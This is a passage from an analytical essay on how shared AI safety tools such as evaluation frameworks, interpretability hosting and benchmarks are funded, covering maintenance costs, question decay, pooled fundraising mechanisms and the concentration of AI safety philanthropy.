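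These are correlations from a single point in time, and a package in trouble may attract more helpers. The study also counted people, not money. Still, the people who fixed bugs in underproduced packages tended to be well connected within Debian, and Champion and Hill suggest they may have been overcommitted. They conclude that the best case is a dedicated maintainer who looks after few other packages. For shared AI safety tools, this suggests that many people giving an hour a week may be a poor substitute for one full-time engineer.

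Gaps in funding can also do lasting damage. Nassif and Robillard's 2017 study of eight open-source projects, which Champion and Hill cite, found that when maintainers left, those who stayed tended not to take over their parts of the code. If a pool misses its target for a year and the engineers find other jobs, it has to pay new engineers to learn the code the next year.

Maintenance is therefore better suited to a steady payer, or a few funders who commit for several years at a time. A large annual budget that can fall at short notice is less useful, as Arcadia found with AISI. Fees could cover part of the cost, because maintainers can charge for their time even if the software is free. Arcadia tried to keep spare capacity for prominent users who needed an answer within about a day, and an AI company or a government institute might pay to have that service guaranteed.

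### Machines that have to stay on

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation has funded, runs large models on shared GPUs so researchers can study them with NNsight. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up features that sparse autoencoders have found and try them out on models. According to Manifund, Neuronpedia began as a $2,500 proposal on the Manifund site and grew into infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

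That was enough to start a website, but it would not keep a large model running for long. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the pair costs about $35,000 a year, and $2,500 would cover 26 days. A model with 405 billion parameters needs at least eleven such GPUs, which would cost about $193,000 a year. Staff, and spare memory for the researchers' own calculations, would add to these costs.

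The GPUs cost the same whether anyone uses them or not, but researchers wait longer as the machines fill up. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and job lengths, the average wait is

t·ρ/(1 − ρ)

where *t* is the average length of a job and *ρ* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. Take two-minute jobs on the pair of GPUs that costs $4 an hour.

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Hardware cost per job |
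| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13 seconds | $1.33 |
| 50% | 2 minutes | $0.27 |
| 80% | 8 minutes | $0.17 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | $0.15 |
| 95% | 38 minutes | $0.14 |

Raising use of a shared service from 90% to 95% of capacity takes only about 6% more jobs but more than doubles the wait for everyone. If the service is free, a researcher has no reason to consider that delay when deciding whether to submit a job. An operator can limit use through the queue itself, through a quota for each researcher, by approving projects in advance, or by charging. Approval can separate urgent safety tests from idle experiments, which a queue does not, but someone has to read the applications.

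A fee makes researchers consider the cost of their jobs and helps pay for the hardware. If the hardware is in use 80% of the time, 17 cents a job would cover it. A new service that is busy only 10% of the time would have to charge $1.33 a job, which could drive away the users it needs to bring the price down. The charge would also exclude students and others with no research budget, whom a public service may exist to help.

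User fees therefore suit hosting better than software, but probably not from the first day. A steady funder could pay for basic capacity and a free allowance for each researcher, while companies and heavy users pay for the rest. A voluntary pool seems least suitable, because non-contributors could use up the capacity that contributors pay for.

Users of frameworks pay most of the computing cost, because they run the tests on their own machines or pay an AI company for access to its models. This can be a large expense for an organisation that tests many models. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, though the grant may also fund other research.

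Many tools also rely on hosting that a company provides for free. Inspect Evals needs two Hugging Face libraries to run, and developers of all kinds keep models and datasets on Hugging Face's servers. Nvidia, which sells most of the GPUs used for AI, bought Hugging Face in 2026 and will decide how much of this hosting remains free. It has a reason to keep the site open, since people who download models need hardware to run them. In Olson's terms, Nvidia would be a large member that pays for a shared good partly because it benefits privately.

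The host's interests could change, and it could then limit downloads or charge for storage. The tools would survive, because anyone may copy openly licensed files to another site. But somebody would have to pay for the new storage and traffic, and maintainers would have to update every test that still pointed to the old address. Keeping a second copy in advance is cheap for small datasets but more expensive for large models.

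### Test questions that wear out

A secret test question can become useless if it leaks into a model's training data, because a correct answer may then show only that the model has memorised it. Even questions that stay secret become less useful once every model passes the test, because the results no longer show which models are better.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model both kinds of loss. A model with true ability *q* gets a score of

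s = q + ξ + ε/B

The term *ξ* is a systematic error, such as the inflated score of a model that has seen the questions. *ε* is random noise, and *B* is the validity of the test. If *B* falls by half, the typical random error doubles. In practice, scores on an old test bunch together near 100% and do not scatter more widely, so the formula makes most sense as a description of noise relative to the real differences between models.

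Validity is the sum of what all the questions contribute, with more important questions counting for more. Each question contributes

d = φ(θ − c)·(1 − z)

Here *θ* is the difficulty of the question, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z* is the question's exposure, from 0 (fully secret) to 1 (completely predictable by models or their developers). The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question that is far too easy or hard contributes little, because all models get the same result on it.

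Suppose a test has four equally important questions with difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that *φ*(*x*) is e^(−x²), a bell-shaped curve.

| Ability of the best models | Validity if the questions stay secret | Validity if each is half exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Keeping the test secret doubles its validity at every level of ability, but secrecy cannot keep the test useful once models' ability exceeds the difficulty of its hardest question. Somebody then has to write new questions.

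Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster as questions get harder. The experts who can write hard questions are scarce, and hiring many less expert writers mostly produces more easy ones. If the cost of a useful question doubles with each step in AI ability, from $1,000 at level 4 to $4,000 at level 6, the cost of replacing a 300-question test rises from $300,000 to $1.2 million. The threshold for a usable test then rises as AI improves, whereas coding agents may lower the threshold for building software.

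The model then compares what a private producer spends on validity with what would be best for everyone. The producer captures only a fraction *α* of the benefits and ignores the rest. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on new questions brings 4·ln(1 + *I*) million dollars in benefits. Another dollar then brings 4/(1 + *I*) dollars, so spending $3 million is best for everyone. A producer that captures half of the benefits stops at $1 million. One that captures a quarter spends nothing, because even its first dollar would return no more than a dollar.

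A test also needs new money every year. In the model, next year's validity is

(1 − δ)·B + A

where *δ* is the share that the test loses in a year and *A* is what new questions add. A test that loses 30% of its validity each year needs new questions worth 30% to stay where it is. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 60%, the producer has to add twice as much. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing who writes them, how the organisation checks for leaks and when it retires old questions.

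Most of the argument rests on assumptions.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Scores become less informative as validity falls | True by the way the model defines validity |
| Tests lose validity as models improve and questions leak | Assumed, with examples from earlier research |
| Harder evaluation work costs more | Measured indirectly, through experts' pay |
| The cost of new questions rises faster and faster | Assumed |
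| Private producers spend too little | Follows from assuming that they capture only part of the benefit |

Esposito and Zhang cite a report that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its release, as well as documented contamination in GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both examples support the claim that tests lose their value over time, but neither gives a rate for tests in general.

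The pay figures come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These professionals earned on average about 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those who did the hardest quarter of the tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

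This is reasonable evidence that difficult expert work costs more. It does not show that the cost of a question rises as models improve, because it compares different tasks rather than costs over time. Many of the tasks may also have had little to do with writing benchmark questions. The size of the underinvestment is unknown because nobody has measured *α*, which Esposito and Zhang list among the questions for future research.

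The owner of a secret test can charge user fees because it can refuse to run the test. A developer might pay to have its model tested if customers or regulators trust the result. But the public also benefits from the scores and pays nothing, so fees would probably leave too little money for new questions. Fees could also compromise the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that developers have more to gain from steering a test towards their own strengths when more depends on the scores, and a developer that pays most of the fees would be in a good position to do this.

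It is therefore better for a steady funder, independent of the companies whose models are tested, to pay for writing new questions. Fees can cover the cost of each test run. Coefficient Giving has funded this kind of work on a small scale. In March 2025 it granted Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems.

Several funders could also pool their money for new questions, as long as they do not all ask to see them. If each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking the questions each year, the yearly chance of a leak is 1% with one holder and 18% with twenty. Abbas and colleagues note that there is still no standard way to run private test sets without risking contamination, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to include results from them.

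## Ways to combine many small contributions

Forty small groups that want the same framework need someone to collect their money and a rule that gives each group a reason to pay. Fundraisers, economists and programmers have devised several such rules, but most still require at least one large contributor.

### Seed money

Fundraisers often announce a campaign only after one donor has paid part of the cost. *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 1998) explains why that first gift can matter so much. If no donor would pay a project's minimum cost alone, everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium. The first gift reduces the amount still needed. Once one of the remaining donors would rather pay that amount than go without the project, everyone giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

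The size of the lead gift needed depends on how much the most eager remaining contributor would pay. If an institute would pay up to $1.7 million for a $2 million framework, a lead gift slightly above $300,000 is enough. If the most eager remaining contributor is one of the forty groups and would pay only $100,000, the lead gift has to exceed $1.9 million, which is 95% of the cost. So Andreoni's argument for small seed gifts works best in groups that include a fairly large contributor besides the lead donor.

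A smaller gift may still help in two ways that the argument leaves out. It reduces everyone's share, and it shows the others that somebody has examined the project and thinks it is worth funding. *The Informational Value of Sequential Fundraising* (Vesterlund 2003) models the second effect.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested seed money on real donors in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*. They wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university that wanted to buy computers at $3,000 each. They told different households that the university already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% increased donations nearly sixfold, because more households gave and their gifts were larger. A promise to refund the money if the campaign failed increased donations by only about 20%.

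The missing amount also fell, from $2,700 to $1,000 per computer. Because donations rose almost sixfold while the gap shrank by a factor of 2.7, the share of the gap that donors covered rose about fifteenfold. The experiment can't distinguish between Andreoni's explanation and Vesterlund's, and households sending $20 to a university are a poor guide to how an institute with a procurement office would behave. But real donors were spending their own money, so the result is stronger evidence than most of the laboratory games.

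A current campaign is near the low end of that range. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source programs, wants to raise $10 million for a programme that supports the software underneath AI systems for at least three years. According to FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic's $1.5M Into 'Responsible AI' Initiative*, it started with $1.5 million from Anthropic and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, which together make up 17.5% of the goal. Apache can presumably spend whatever it raises, so missing the goal would mean a smaller programme, whereas the same $1.75 million would produce nothing usable if it went to a framework with a hard threshold.

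### Paying contributors when a project fails

A refund alone gives a busy organisation little reason to pledge. *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes that, if a project misses its funding target, everyone who pledged also gets a payment.

Each of the forty groups must decide whether to pledge $50,000 to a framework that needs all forty pledges. The organiser promises to refund every pledger and add $2,000 if the campaign fails. A group that pledges gains $50,000 if the other 39 also pledge, and $2,000 if any of them refuses. A group that stays out gains nothing in either case. Pledging is better whatever the others do, so all forty should pledge, in which case the organiser pays no bonus.

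The bonus is much less effective when the project doesn't need every group. Suppose the framework needs 25 of the forty groups to pledge $80,000 each. A group that expects 25 others to pledge would rather use the framework without paying. If all forty groups pledge with the same probability, the equilibrium looks like this.

| Bonus per pledger | Chance that a group pledges | Chance of 25 pledges | Average payout if the campaign fails |
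| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | About one in a million | $0 |
| $2,000 | 48% | 5% | $38,000 |
| $20,000 | 56% | 26% | $420,000 |

A bonus large enough to matter here costs a lot, because most campaigns still fail and about half of the groups collect the bonus. An organiser should therefore ask everyone it needs for an equal share, rather than set a target that can be met without some contributors.

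Letting groups choose their own amounts brings back the near miss, in which each of the forty offers $48,700 and nobody closes the $52,000 gap. In *The Provision Point Mechanism with Refund Bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) suggested paying each group a bonus in proportion to its pledge if the project fails. With a 10% bonus, no shortfall is stable. Any group can earn more by raising its offer as long as the project still fails, so offers rise until the total is a dollar short. A group offering $50,000 then adds the last dollar, because the framework would leave it $50,000 better off, while the bonus would pay it only $5,000.

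Somebody has to guarantee the bonus before the campaign starts. In the last example, the guarantor could owe almost $200,000, about a tenth of what a funder would pay to buy the framework outright. If the theory is right, the guarantor usually keeps that money.

In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested a version in the laboratory in which only early contributors could earn a bonus. This worked about as well as offering everyone a bonus and cost less. They also found that bonuses could raise the rate of successful campaigns by 50% or more and could pay for themselves, even after counting the failed campaigns.

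Pledges to a software project raise problems that don't arise in laboratory experiments. A group might pledge money it doesn't have, hoping to collect a bonus from a campaign it expects to fail, so the organiser needs to hold the money or sign contracts. A public institute may also struggle to explain why it signed an agreement that pays out if the project collapses.

### Matching money that follows the number of givers

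A large funder that wants to support useful tools may not know which ones those are. Matching small gifts is one way to find out. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula for the match that is now known as quadratic funding. To find what a project should receive, take the square root of each gift, add the roots together, and square the sum:

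F = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

The same $10,000 produces very different results depending on how many people give it.

| Gifts | Total given | Project receives | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 4 of $2,500 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 25 of $400 | $10,000 | $250,000 | $240,000 |
| 100 of $100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

The formula addresses the problem that each user gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution. Suppose each of 100 users gains one cent from every dollar that a tool receives. Another dollar for the tool is then worth a dollar to the users together, so they should be willing to provide it. Without a match, a user who gives a dollar gets back only one cent. Under the formula, when all 100 users give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them brings the tool about $100, which is worth a dollar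 to that user. Each user, acting in its own interest, therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the tool is worth a dollar to the whole group.

Under quadratic funding, when *N* contributors give equal amounts, the project receives *N* times what they gave, so they pay 1/*N* of its budget and the matching fund pays the rest. The forty groups could fund their $2 million framework with gifts of $1,250 each, or $50,000 in total, and the matching fund would pay the other $1.95 million. Quadratic funding is therefore closer to a vote on how to spend a large funder's money than to a way of pooling small contributions, though the voters also have to give some of their own money.

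Few funders will promise an unlimited match, so in practice organisers set aside a fixed amount and scale every match down to fit. With $500,000 available, the framework would end up with at most $550,000, well short of its threshold, and the groups would not know that when they gave. Scaling matters less for a tool that can use any amount, such as a running framework with a long list of bugs.

Anyone who can pretend to be several people can exploit the formula. A developer with $10,000 could open 100 accounts, give $100 to its own project from each, and receive $1 million. Checking identities prevents this and should be fairly easy when the contributors are known laboratories and institutes. The organiser would still have to decide whether a university with twelve research groups counts as one contributor or twelve.

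Real contributors can also collude. Suppose ten laboratories each maintain a library and have $1,000 to give. If each gives $1,000 to its own library, every library receives $1,000. If each gives $100 to all ten, every library receives $10,000. The laboratories have spent no more and haven't lied about who they are, but the matching fund pays an extra $90,000. Buterin has proposed smaller matches for pairs of contributors who support the same projects. But ten honest laboratories that all rely on the same few tools would look much like colluders, and in a field this small they would often know each other too.

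### Splitting the bill between funders

Philanthropists who like the same project would each rather pay last, whereas investors want to buy into a promising company early. Lightcone Commons, a philanthropic funding platform, explains on its website that a donor who lets others go first has more money left for the things only that donor cares about. This is the same waiting game as before, but between funders who may each want dozens of projects funded.

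Lightcone Commons belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong. It uses the S-process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has used the method as an evaluator, describes it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Each participant draws a curve for each project, showing how much the next dollar would be worth at every level of funding. A program then goes through the participants in turn, giving each one's money to the project where their curves value the next dollar most.

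For example, an evaluator might value the first dollar for a framework at 10 points and let the value fall steadily to 4 points at $500,000. If the next-best tool starts at 6 points, the framework gets the first $333,000 and the two tools share any further money. Funders can draw curves for evaluators in the same way, trusting one with the first million dollars and another with the next.

When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, a $500,000 project costs them $450,000 and $50,000. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced the platform, Lightcone Infrastructure head Oliver Habryka adds a rule for funders who disagree about how much a project should get. They split the cost in the same proportion up to the lower limit, and the funder with the higher limit covers the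 rest. If the larger funder wants the project to get only $300,000, it pays $270,000, and the smaller one pays $30,000 plus the remaining $200,000.

This leaves funders with an incentive to understate how much they want a project funded. A larger funder that wants the full $500,000 project funded could claim to want only $300,000 of it and save $180,000, provided the smaller funder makes up the difference. It could also give some of its money outside the platform. Bringing $4 million to the round instead of $9 million would reduce its share from 90% to 80%. Mowshowitz accepts that participants can game the system to some extent, but argues that the others would notice. He has an interest in the platform's success, since evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, but his argument is reasonable for a small circle of funders who expect to meet again every three months.

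Funders can see one another's allocations and respond to any change before the round closes, which happens only when everyone has approved their final list. They then have two months to send the money, and Habryka says he will permanently bar any funder that doesn't. This resembles the conditional agreements that students in laboratory games cannot make. Funders can also rescue a tool that needs a minimum amount of money to be useful. Falling curves suit projects that improve with every dollar, but a $2 million framework may be worth nothing at $1.4 million. If the program stops there, a funder has to notice and either add the last $600,000 or withdraw its money.

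When Habryka announced the first round in July 2026, he expected it to distribute $15–25 million to many kinds of charitable projects, not only AI safety tools. He listed eight tentative funders, whose amounts total about $24.3 million.

| Funder | Planned amount | Share of a $500,000 project that all eight want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | $206,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5 million | $103,000 |
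| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million | $62,000 |
| A second anonymous donor | At least $2 million | $41,000 |
| Long Term Future Fund | $2 million | $41,000 |
| ARM Fund | $2 million | $41,000 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | $100,000 | $2,000 |

The two smallest funders would gain the most from sharing costs. Stuhlmüller could put $2,000 toward a $500,000 tool and keep the rest of his money for other projects. But his contribution would hardly matter to the round, while Tallinn would provide 41% of it and Moskovitz another 21%. Caleb Parikh leads both of the mid-sized funds, so there are fewer independent decision-makers than the list of funders suggests.

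Tallinn's money depended on $10 million from the other funders. On these figures they had $14.3 million, so the condition was met. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million, they would have had about $9.3 million, and the round could have lost $15 million. A condition like this gives other funders a good reason to join, because it makes their gifts pivotal, but it also makes the round more fragile than a list of eight funders suggests.

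Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants. Earlier use of the S-process provides little evidence of how well it divides costs, because one funder often supplied the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators made recommendations to Tallinn alone. The amounts could still be large. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports an expected total of $19.86 million, above an estimate of $5–15 million.

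A separate feature, repaying early grants, more directly addresses the incentive to give last. A funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it money, the first $10,000 of the award repays the budget. The early grantor therefore loses nothing if the round funds the project. Otherwise, they bear the cost alone, although funders may choose to repay grants to projects that nearly made the cut. An arrangement like this could have supported Inspect Evals during its three-month gap without three regrantors having to cover the cost permanently.

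Evaluators' time may become the main constraint. Mowshowitz writes that SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after an initial filter, and that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. That should help, but an application for a small interpretability library could go unread if no evaluator in the round knows the subject. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, including the evaluators' 2%, so sharing a $500,000 project costs them $25,000 in fees. Two foundations that already talk to each other could avoid these fees by arranging the split themselves.

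### Joint funds

Contributors can also pool their money and let a single organisation choose the projects. They give up some control but no longer have to agree on each tool, which was the main problem for players choosing between several similar goods. A developer can apply once instead of approaching every contributor.

The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It has £27 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropic organisations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the institute announced 60 grantees. Business Today reports that grants will typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and that OpenAI says its money won't influence which projects the fund selects.

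OpenAI also says that its contribution simply lets the fund support more of the projects it has vetted. That is true only if the other partners don't reduce their own contributions in response. In the standard model they would, but these partners have such different purposes that they seem unlikely to offset OpenAI's contribution in full.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million grant for open-source security that Kroah-Hartman welcomed. Help Net Security lists the backers as Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money goes through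 Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which work with the maintainers.

The grant's seven backers belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the grant is less widely shared than it looks. Published totals seldom show who paid the most, but the largest of the five contributors must have paid at least a fifth.

| Fund | Total | Share from the largest contributor |
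| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcone Commons, first-round plan | About $24.3 million | 41% |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | At least 21% |
| Open-source security grant | $12.5 million | At least 20% |
| AI Safety Fund, at launch | More than $10 million | At least 12.5% |

The true shares in the last three rows could be much higher. The announcement of the security grant could have listed the same names if one company had paid $10 million and the other four groups had shared the remaining $2.5 million. A developer who depends on a joint fund would want to know how the cost is divided, because losing the largest contributor would remove a fifth of the security grant if the five groups paid equally, but four-fifths if one paid $10 million.

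None of these funds pools contributions from anyone like the forty small groups. Their members include some of the world's largest companies, governments and very rich individuals, and none of the funds exists mainly to pay for evaluation or interpretability tools. A handful of large contributors do seem able to reach eight-figure totals together when an established organisation handles the money. A small laboratory could join such a fund, but $50,000 would be only 0.4% of a $12.5 million pool, and the laboratory would have good reason to think the fund would do the same work without it.

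### Tools in small pieces

Small contributors can avoid raising money if they build the tool themselves, one part at a time. Baldwin and Clark (2006) argue in *The Architecture of Participation* that programs made of separate modules attract more developers and reduce free riding.

Suppose two laboratories each value a framework at $60,000, and building it would take $40,000 of one laboratory's staff time. If the framework has to be built in one piece, each laboratory has a reason to wait, because the builder gains $20,000 and the other gains $60,000. If it can instead be divided into two modules that work separately, each worth $30,000 to both laboratories and costing $20,000 to build, then once one laboratory builds the first module, the other gains another $10,000 by building the second. Each ends up $40,000 ahead. One laboratory could still wait for the other to build both, but sharing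 the work is now also an equilibrium.

This works because either laboratory would have paid for the whole framework. Dividing the tool helps the forty groups less. If they split the $2 million framework into forty modules, each module costs $50,000 but is worth an average of $2,500 to a group, so no group would build one on those terms. Modules help such groups only if the groups value different ones. For example, a group that studies hacking might value the sealed environment for hacking tests at $60,000 and the other modules at very little. It would then build that module for its own use and could release it to everyone.

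Modules also let users combine the best parts of several attempts. If a framework has two halves, and each attempt at a half has an even chance of being worth 10 points or nothing, one attempt at the whole framework is worth 10 points on average. If two teams each build a complete framework and users must choose between them, the better one is worth 13.75 points on average. If users can take the better version of each half, the average rises to 15. Baldwin and Clark call this the option value of a modular design, and it gives developers a reason to build new versions of existing parts.

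Benkler adds in *Coase's Penguin* that the size of the smallest useful contribution determines how many people can take part. One of his examples is a NASA project that asked volunteers to mark craters on pictures of Mars, a task that took minutes. In its first six months, more than 85,000 people visited the site and made over 1.9 million entries. Several people marked each crater so a computer could average out their mistakes, and the combined results were almost as good as those of an experienced geologist.

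Someone who understands the framework has to read each contribution, however small, because different people's versions of a scoring function can't simply be averaged. If a tool needs 2,000 hours of work and a maintainer needs three hours to review each piece, dividing the work into 50 pieces of 40 hours requires 150 hours of review. Dividing it into 1,000 pieces of two hours requires 3,000 hours of review, more than building the tool. Very small pieces attract more volunteers but need a larger paid staff to review them, unless a program can do most of the checking.

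## Who has paid for AI safety tools so far

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. But most of the best-known evaluation and interpretability tools began inside a government institute, an AI company or a small group of researchers, and the philanthropic totals leave out what governments and companies spend on their own work.

### Philanthropic money for AI safety as a whole

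Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The figures below, from the 1 November edition, cover all AI safety work, including policy research and training courses. Nobody appears to have published a total for shared tools alone.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
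| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
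| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The concentration index is the sum of the funders' squared shares. If *n* funders gave equal amounts, it would be 1/*n*, so 0.54 is close to the value for two equal funders and 0.33 is the value for three. The actual shares are far from equal, since Coefficient gave more than all the other funders combined in both years.

The figures in the 2026 column are mostly plans and estimates, and some plans in this field have been far too low and others far too high. SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have materialised.

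Much of the expected fall in concentration comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and by November 2026 it had not published the list of grants it was finalising in June. Without the Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62% and the index would be 0.42.

Coefficient's own figure is also uncertain, because the $1 billion it allocated was for catastrophic risks in general, some of which may have little to do with AI. By mid-October its public database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds, but it omits some large grants, including $160 million to the research organisation Resolution. If Coefficient gave $500 million to AI safety and all other funders gave what they planned, its share would be only 37%.

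Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. Manifund doesn't think this overlap changes the overall picture.

Money from the same donor can also appear in separate rows. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving those sums to Coefficient's row raises its 2026 share to 56% and the index to 0.35. But some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funding it directed from them more than doubled.

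Governments and AI companies are a larger omission. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound). That would put it second in the 2025 column, although it spends much of its money on its own staff, whereas foundations mostly make grants. Nvidia has committed computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

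Manifund's *Trace* database lists more than 4,900 grants, but adding up those for evaluation software would give an unreliable total. An AI assigned most of the subject labels, and Manifund guesses totals for funders that don't report their grants. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, it can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

### Which funders could meet a threshold

For shared tools, the size of a typical grant is more informative than the yearly totals. Dividing each funder's 2025 giving by its number of grants gives its average grant, which shows how many such grants a $2 million framework would need.

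| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Average grants needed for $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 232 | $1.8 million | 1.1 |
| SFF | 88 | $390,000 | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 | 5 |
| Manifund | 144 | $41,000 | 49 |

Coefficient's grants vary widely around the average, from $12,000 to $160 million, so many would not cover the framework either. Still, a developer who needs $2 million could plausibly get it from Coefficient in a single grant. On Manifund, where the largest grants are about $500,000, the same developer would have to persuade several donors at once.

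Small grants can start a project that a large funder later takes over. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, an interpretability research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund chose this success story for an appeal for its own grant programme, and the appeal gives no failure rate. The case does fit Andreoni's account of seed money in one respect, because the first donors only had to pay for the start.

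### A second large donor joins SFF

SFF's last two rounds are a rare example of how a large donor responds when another joins. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only funder, and the round recommended $34.33 million in grants. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and is paying $29.03 million, while Tallinn is paying $34.10 million. Tallinn's contribution fell by $230,000, less than 1% of what Moskovitz added.

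The standard model predicts a much larger fall. In the earlier example with a single owner, the owner cut its own gift by 90% of what the newcomer gave, which here would have been about $26 million.

This comparison is limited because nobody knows what Tallinn would have given in 2026 on his own. If he would have given $50 million, then he cut his contribution by about $16 million when Moskovitz joined, and crowding out was 55%. Some of Moskovitz's money might also have reached the same projects through Coefficient, in which case he was not really a new donor. The round also funded many kinds of work besides tools. The most I would conclude is that full crowding out looks unlikely for these two donors, unless Tallinn had planned to nearly double his giving.

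### Who pays for the tests in system cards

When an AI company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which describes the model and the tests run on it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from these documents rather than from grants. It matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

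The developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. An average card cites about seven evaluations, so about two come from outside. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and the developers sometimes help fund them.

These percentages count evaluations rather than money, so a multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon counts as much as a month of attempts to break into a server. A company that runs a public test collection on its own model has carried out an internal evaluation with shared tools, so the 68% does not mean that developers rely on private ones.

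The study also reports that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides the outside evaluators' funding, and that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some comparison with chance is necessary because random allocation also gives uneven results. Suppose ten funders each have an equal chance of being behind any of thirty grants. Perfectly equal shares would give a concentration index of 0.10, but the average under random allocation is

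1/10 + (1 − 1/10)/30 = 0.13

An observed index of 0.14 would then be unremarkable, while 0.30 would call for an explanation.

Such a test is fairly easy to pass. Coefficient gave about 40 times as much as Schmidt Sciences in 2025, so we shouldn't expect the two to fund evaluators equally often. The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. A funder that supports three of them will appear repeatedly. The finding is good evidence that a few funders matter a lot, but it doesn't establish that any one of them is dominant, meaning that nobody else could make up for its withdrawal.

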